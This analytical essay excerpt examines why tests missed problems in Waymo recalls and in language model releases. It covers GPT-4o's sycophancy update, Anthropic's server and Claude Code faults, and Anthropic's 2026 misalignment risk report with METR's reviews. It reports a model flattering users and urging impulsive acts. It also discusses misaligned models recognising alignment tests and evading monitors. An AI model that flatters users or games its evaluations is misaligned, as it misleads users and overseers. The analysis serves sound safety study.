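Ten months later, on November 6, 2026, NHTSA took up that narrower claim by opening a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall solved the problem. The query covers 2,895 cars. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) quotes the agency's document, RQ26006. NHTSA had identified "a large number of reported incidents", and "a majority" of those in its earlier investigation came after November 17, 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the fix. The agency will assess the fix and look for the causes of the later incidents, but it has not yet found that the fix failed.

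"A majority" is a share of incidents, not a rate, so it doesn't show whether the fix worked. The faulty release had been in wide use for about nine weeks before Waymo finished installing the fix. If NHTSA's count runs up to the start of the query, it covers about 50 weeks afterwards. At a constant weekly rate, about 85% of the incidents would have come after the fix, or around 80% excluding school holidays. A share of 55% would therefore mean that the fix had helped a good deal, and a share of 95% that incidents had become more frequent. The fleet also drove more miles in the later period, so a constant rate per mile would put an even larger share after the fix.

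*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, mentions 19 violations documented by the Austin school district and six by schools in Atlanta. In one of the Austin cases, a car drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo says its cars have had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny. The lack of citations is encouraging but not conclusive, because the police don't cite every violation, and the first event on Waymo's own list didn't lead to a citation.

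Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the fix. It is unclear whether the software was to blame, because some of the later incidents may have had a different cause, as the January 12 incident did.

### Flooded roads and police hand signals

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo states in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected water it might not be able to drive through and slowed down but kept going. On faster roads, the software could respond to such water by slowing down without stopping.

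The sensors had detected the hazard, but two assumptions about Waymo's tests could have been false. The tests may have included too few deep floods on fast roads, which would make their conditions unrepresentative. Or they may have included such floods but counted a car that slowed down as a success, which would make the outcome measure wrong. The filing does not support one explanation over the other, so the diagnosis is weak.

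Waymo responded the same day by using weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. A developer that can't make its tests resemble deployment closely enough can sometimes limit deployment to conditions like those it tested. This works immediately, but it relies on good forecasts of where the water will be. The restrictions were an interim remedy, and NHTSA told Waymo to describe the final one in an amended report.

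One of the two November 2026 recalls followed a collision at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), also from Reuters, reports that the Waymo had followed the officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the cars on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

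That description is thin, but it resembles both Cruise crashes. Cruise's software went wrong when the rear of the bus hid the front, and again when it lost track of a pedestrian who had just been hit a few feet away. In all three cases the car had detected the object it needed to avoid, and made the error after losing sight of it. Tests can easily miss such errors if they check whether the car recognises an object but not what it assumes once the object is hidden. The conditions in those tests are unrepresentative in how events unfold over time rather than in where they take place. For Waymo's collision this remains a conjecture, because one brief report of one crash can't show how often the problem occurs or what Waymo had tested.

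### Closed freeway lanes and California's ban

Waymo's crash comparison excludes freeways, so its good record on city streets is not evidence about how safely its cars drive on freeways. Waymo implied that it considered freeway rides safe by offering them.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (June 2026) lists two groups of failures. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made the cars better at recognising closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

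Twelve of these 13 entries happened on two days. When several cars with the same software reach the same closure, they tend to make the same mistake, so the entries are closer to three independent failures than to 13.

In the amended *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says its software remedy is better at recognising construction zones, gives them more weight relative to other hazards and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also changed its procedures so that remote workers can do more for a car that has entered a zone. It began updating the cars on June 16 and resumed freeway driving on June 25.

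The failures returned in the autumn, when eight Waymos entered closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that the company then updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, and three days later three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones. Eight events in 37 days is about one every four and a half days, so the chance of three days without an event would have been about 50% even if the update did nothing. Waymo would have needed about two weeks without an event to be 95% confident that the update had any effect, and longer if we allow for clustering of these events.

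The evidence is mixed on which assumption failed. In June Waymo said that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, or both. Its remedy addressed both causes, but cars still entered closed lanes a few months later. This suggests that Waymo had checked the remedy on closures that didn't represent those the cars later met. But the driving system had also changed. The June recall covered only the fifth generation, and the November recall also covers the sixth.

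California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective November 11. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) describes the two incidents that the department cited. Three Waymos had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Highway 280. The DMV pointed out that Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions.

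Waymo emphasises that the closed-lane events caused no collisions or injuries, while the DMV emphasises that people were working in those lanes. Eleven events without a collision are too few to show which emphasis is right. At 95% confidence, the collision rate for such entries could still be as high as 24%, or 28% if the three cars in one closure count as a single event.

The California freeway ban stays in force until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Waymo has also stopped freeway driving in its other markets. The ban was the company's second freeway halt in California in 2026, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy.

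## Language model releases whose tests missed the problem

Language models also change while people are using them, but their developers don't have to file recall reports. Most of what outsiders know about gaps in the testing comes from accounts the developers chose to publish. In these accounts, developers often explain why their tests missed the problem, an explanation missing from Waymo's filings.

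No company published a bound for any of the releases below, so the claims are only implied. Tests can miss a problem because they measure the wrong thing, include too few trials to show the effect, or were run on a different system from the one users get. Having too few trials breaks none of the seven assumptions, because a valid bound from a small test is wide. The mistake is to conclude from such a test that performance did not drop just because no drop was seen.

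### Flattery in GPT-4o

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had run four kinds of check before the release:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
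|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat performance, personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not block the release |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on use by experts | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

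None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while and was researching related subjects such as emotional reliance, but that research wasn't yet part of the release process. Nobody had told the expert testers to look for flattery, and some of them worried more about the model's tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable test results than to a few people's unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

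OpenAI's own account leaves little doubt that its A/B test measured the wrong outcome. A larger test would only have made OpenAI more certain that users liked the model.

The A/B test was also not fully independent of the training. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so training favoured replies that people rate highly, and the A/B test then counted the same kind of ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Repeating the test with new users would not have corrected for this kind of selection, which also occurs when models are trained to do well on benchmarks.

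Test conditions probably also differed from those in use. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It later added that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A short trial that ends in a thumbs-up can't show how months of agreement affect someone who relies on that advice.

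A trial would have needed many users to detect the worst outcomes. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week. If one in 100,000 made a dangerous decision, that would be 5,000 people a week, but a small trial would probably include no such users.

OpenAI recognised the problem after two days of monitoring early use. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It then said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and let problems such as deception or unreliability block a launch even when the A/B results look good. The new sycophancy tests can't catch a different fault such as calculator hacking. For faults nobody has thought to measure, OpenAI still depends on a tester noticing something odd and on managers acting on it.

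### Faults in Anthropic's servers

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse replies. Anthropic traced the decline to three infrastructure faults. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the faults sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some outputs, and made the system choose poorer responses more often than it should have.

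These faults lay in the machinery that runs the models, so a test of the same model on a healthy server could not have revealed them. The assumption of an unchanged system failed here even though Anthropic had not retrained anything. (OpenAI's replays of GPT-5.4 had a similar mismatch.)

The effect was also small on average. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 were affected in the worst hour. Suppose the model completes 80% of tasks on the right servers and 70% on the wrong ones. Misrouting 16% of requests would then lower the average to 78.4%. A test of 500 tasks has a margin of error of about 3.5 points, so it would probably miss this 1.6-point drop. Running the same 500 tasks only on the wrong servers would have clearly shown the 10-point drop.

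Averages also hid how unevenly the problem affected users. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), an unofficial summary of Anthropic's account, notes that the routing was "sticky", so once a request had reached the wrong server, later requests from the same conversation tended to go there too. In the example above, a user whose requests were misrouted this way would have had the full 10-point drop for a whole session, while most others would have noticed nothing.

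Anthropic also says, in a passage the programmer Willison quotes in *Anthropic*, that its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. If a model writes a garbled line of code, notices it and rewrites it, a benchmark that checks only the finished program records a success, even though the user had to wait and read the garbled version. The measure was too coarse, and would have been even if the tests had run on the right servers. Anthropic later added tests that check for unexpected characters in the output.

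### Three changes to Claude Code

Similar complaints came in the spring of 2026, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around the models:

| Change | In effect | What testing had shown |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly worse results, much shorter waits on most tasks |
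| Deleting old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Passed code reviews, automated tests and use by staff |
| An instruction to write shorter messages | April 16 to April 20 | No drop in several weeks of testing |

The tests of the reasoning setting had detected the effect and its direction correctly. They could not measure whether users would accept slightly worse results for more speed, and users soon said they preferred the better results by default. The problem was more Anthropic's misjudgement of what users value than a failure of detection.

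The bug that deleted old reasoning shows a much clearer difference between the tested and the deployed system. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the software was supposed to clear the model's earlier reasoning once, to save time and money. Instead, it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude kept working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices. Anthropic's engineers had trouble reproducing the bug because the company was running an internal experiment that its customers didn't have, and because an unrelated change to how the program displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tried the public version. The bug also appeared only after an hour's pause, which engineers would have no reason to include in an automated test. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

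Anthropic missed the effect of the shorter messages because its tests were too narrow. When it later removed lines of the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Drops this small are hard to detect. If the success rate fell from 70% to 67%, a comparison with 500 separate tasks per version would have a margin of error of nearly 6 points. An 80% chance of detecting the difference would require about 3,700 tasks per version, or fewer if both versions were given the same tasks. A developer who checks many evaluations will also find a few drops by chance. Chance is less likely here because both models got worse, but Anthropic doesn't report the number of tasks.

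Anthropic says that this did not affect its API, through which other companies' software uses the models. An outsider who ran benchmarks through the API in those weeks would therefore have correctly found nothing wrong with the models, but would have missed the problems in the product. Anthropic has since promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code and to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes the instructions.

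### A low risk that the evidence doesn't establish

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. The rating has no failure rate or confidence level, so it isn't a statistical guarantee from simulated tasks. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report, notes that the previous rating was "very low".

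Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the claim by arguing that its models are unlikely to be very capable of covert action, that severe and pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably limit the harm from most other kinds of misalignment. For the second point, Anthropic relies on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and alignment tests. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. The assessment deals mainly with an unnamed model and with Mythos 5, the model in the AISI incident.

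In October, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could judge the argument but not check the underlying data. Anthropic could veto or redact the review and made no redactions.

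It is consistent to accept the conclusion that a model is probably not misaligned while rejecting the case made for it. Suppose 5% of models like these are dangerously misaligned. A safe model passes the alignment tests 95% of the time, and a misaligned one passes 80% of the time because it recognises many of the tests. After a pass, the probability of misalignment falls from 5% to 4.2%. Anyone who then says "probably not misaligned" will be right about 96% of the time, but would have been right 95% of the time without running the tests. Getting the probability below 0.1% would take tests that a misaligned model fails more than 98% of the time.

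It also matters which layer of the safety argument a reviewer relies on. Suppose, using invented numbers, that catastrophic harm requires a model that is capable of it (5% likely), misaligned (10%) and able to get past the safeguards (20%). If these are independent, the risk is 0.1%. A reviewer who trusts only the capability figure can conclude that the risk is at most 5%, which may still count as low. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the full argument gives a risk of 1%, but the reviewer's upper bound rises to 50%. Real layers are probably not independent, since a more capable model is also likely to be better at evading monitors.

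Safeguards are hard to verify even when the threat is human misuse. The same August report disclosed an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had not noticed earlier in its classifiers for chemical and biological risks, which are automatic filters meant to block dangerous help. More generally, a low success rate for attacks on a fixed test set gives no upper bound on how often attacks will succeed when people adapt them to the defence.

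Evidence about capabilities goes out of date as models improve, and Anthropic's evidence already had weaknesses. According to the blog post on the August report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for the tests to show the limits of their abilities. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's previous report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR had much greater access to Anthropic's data for its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.
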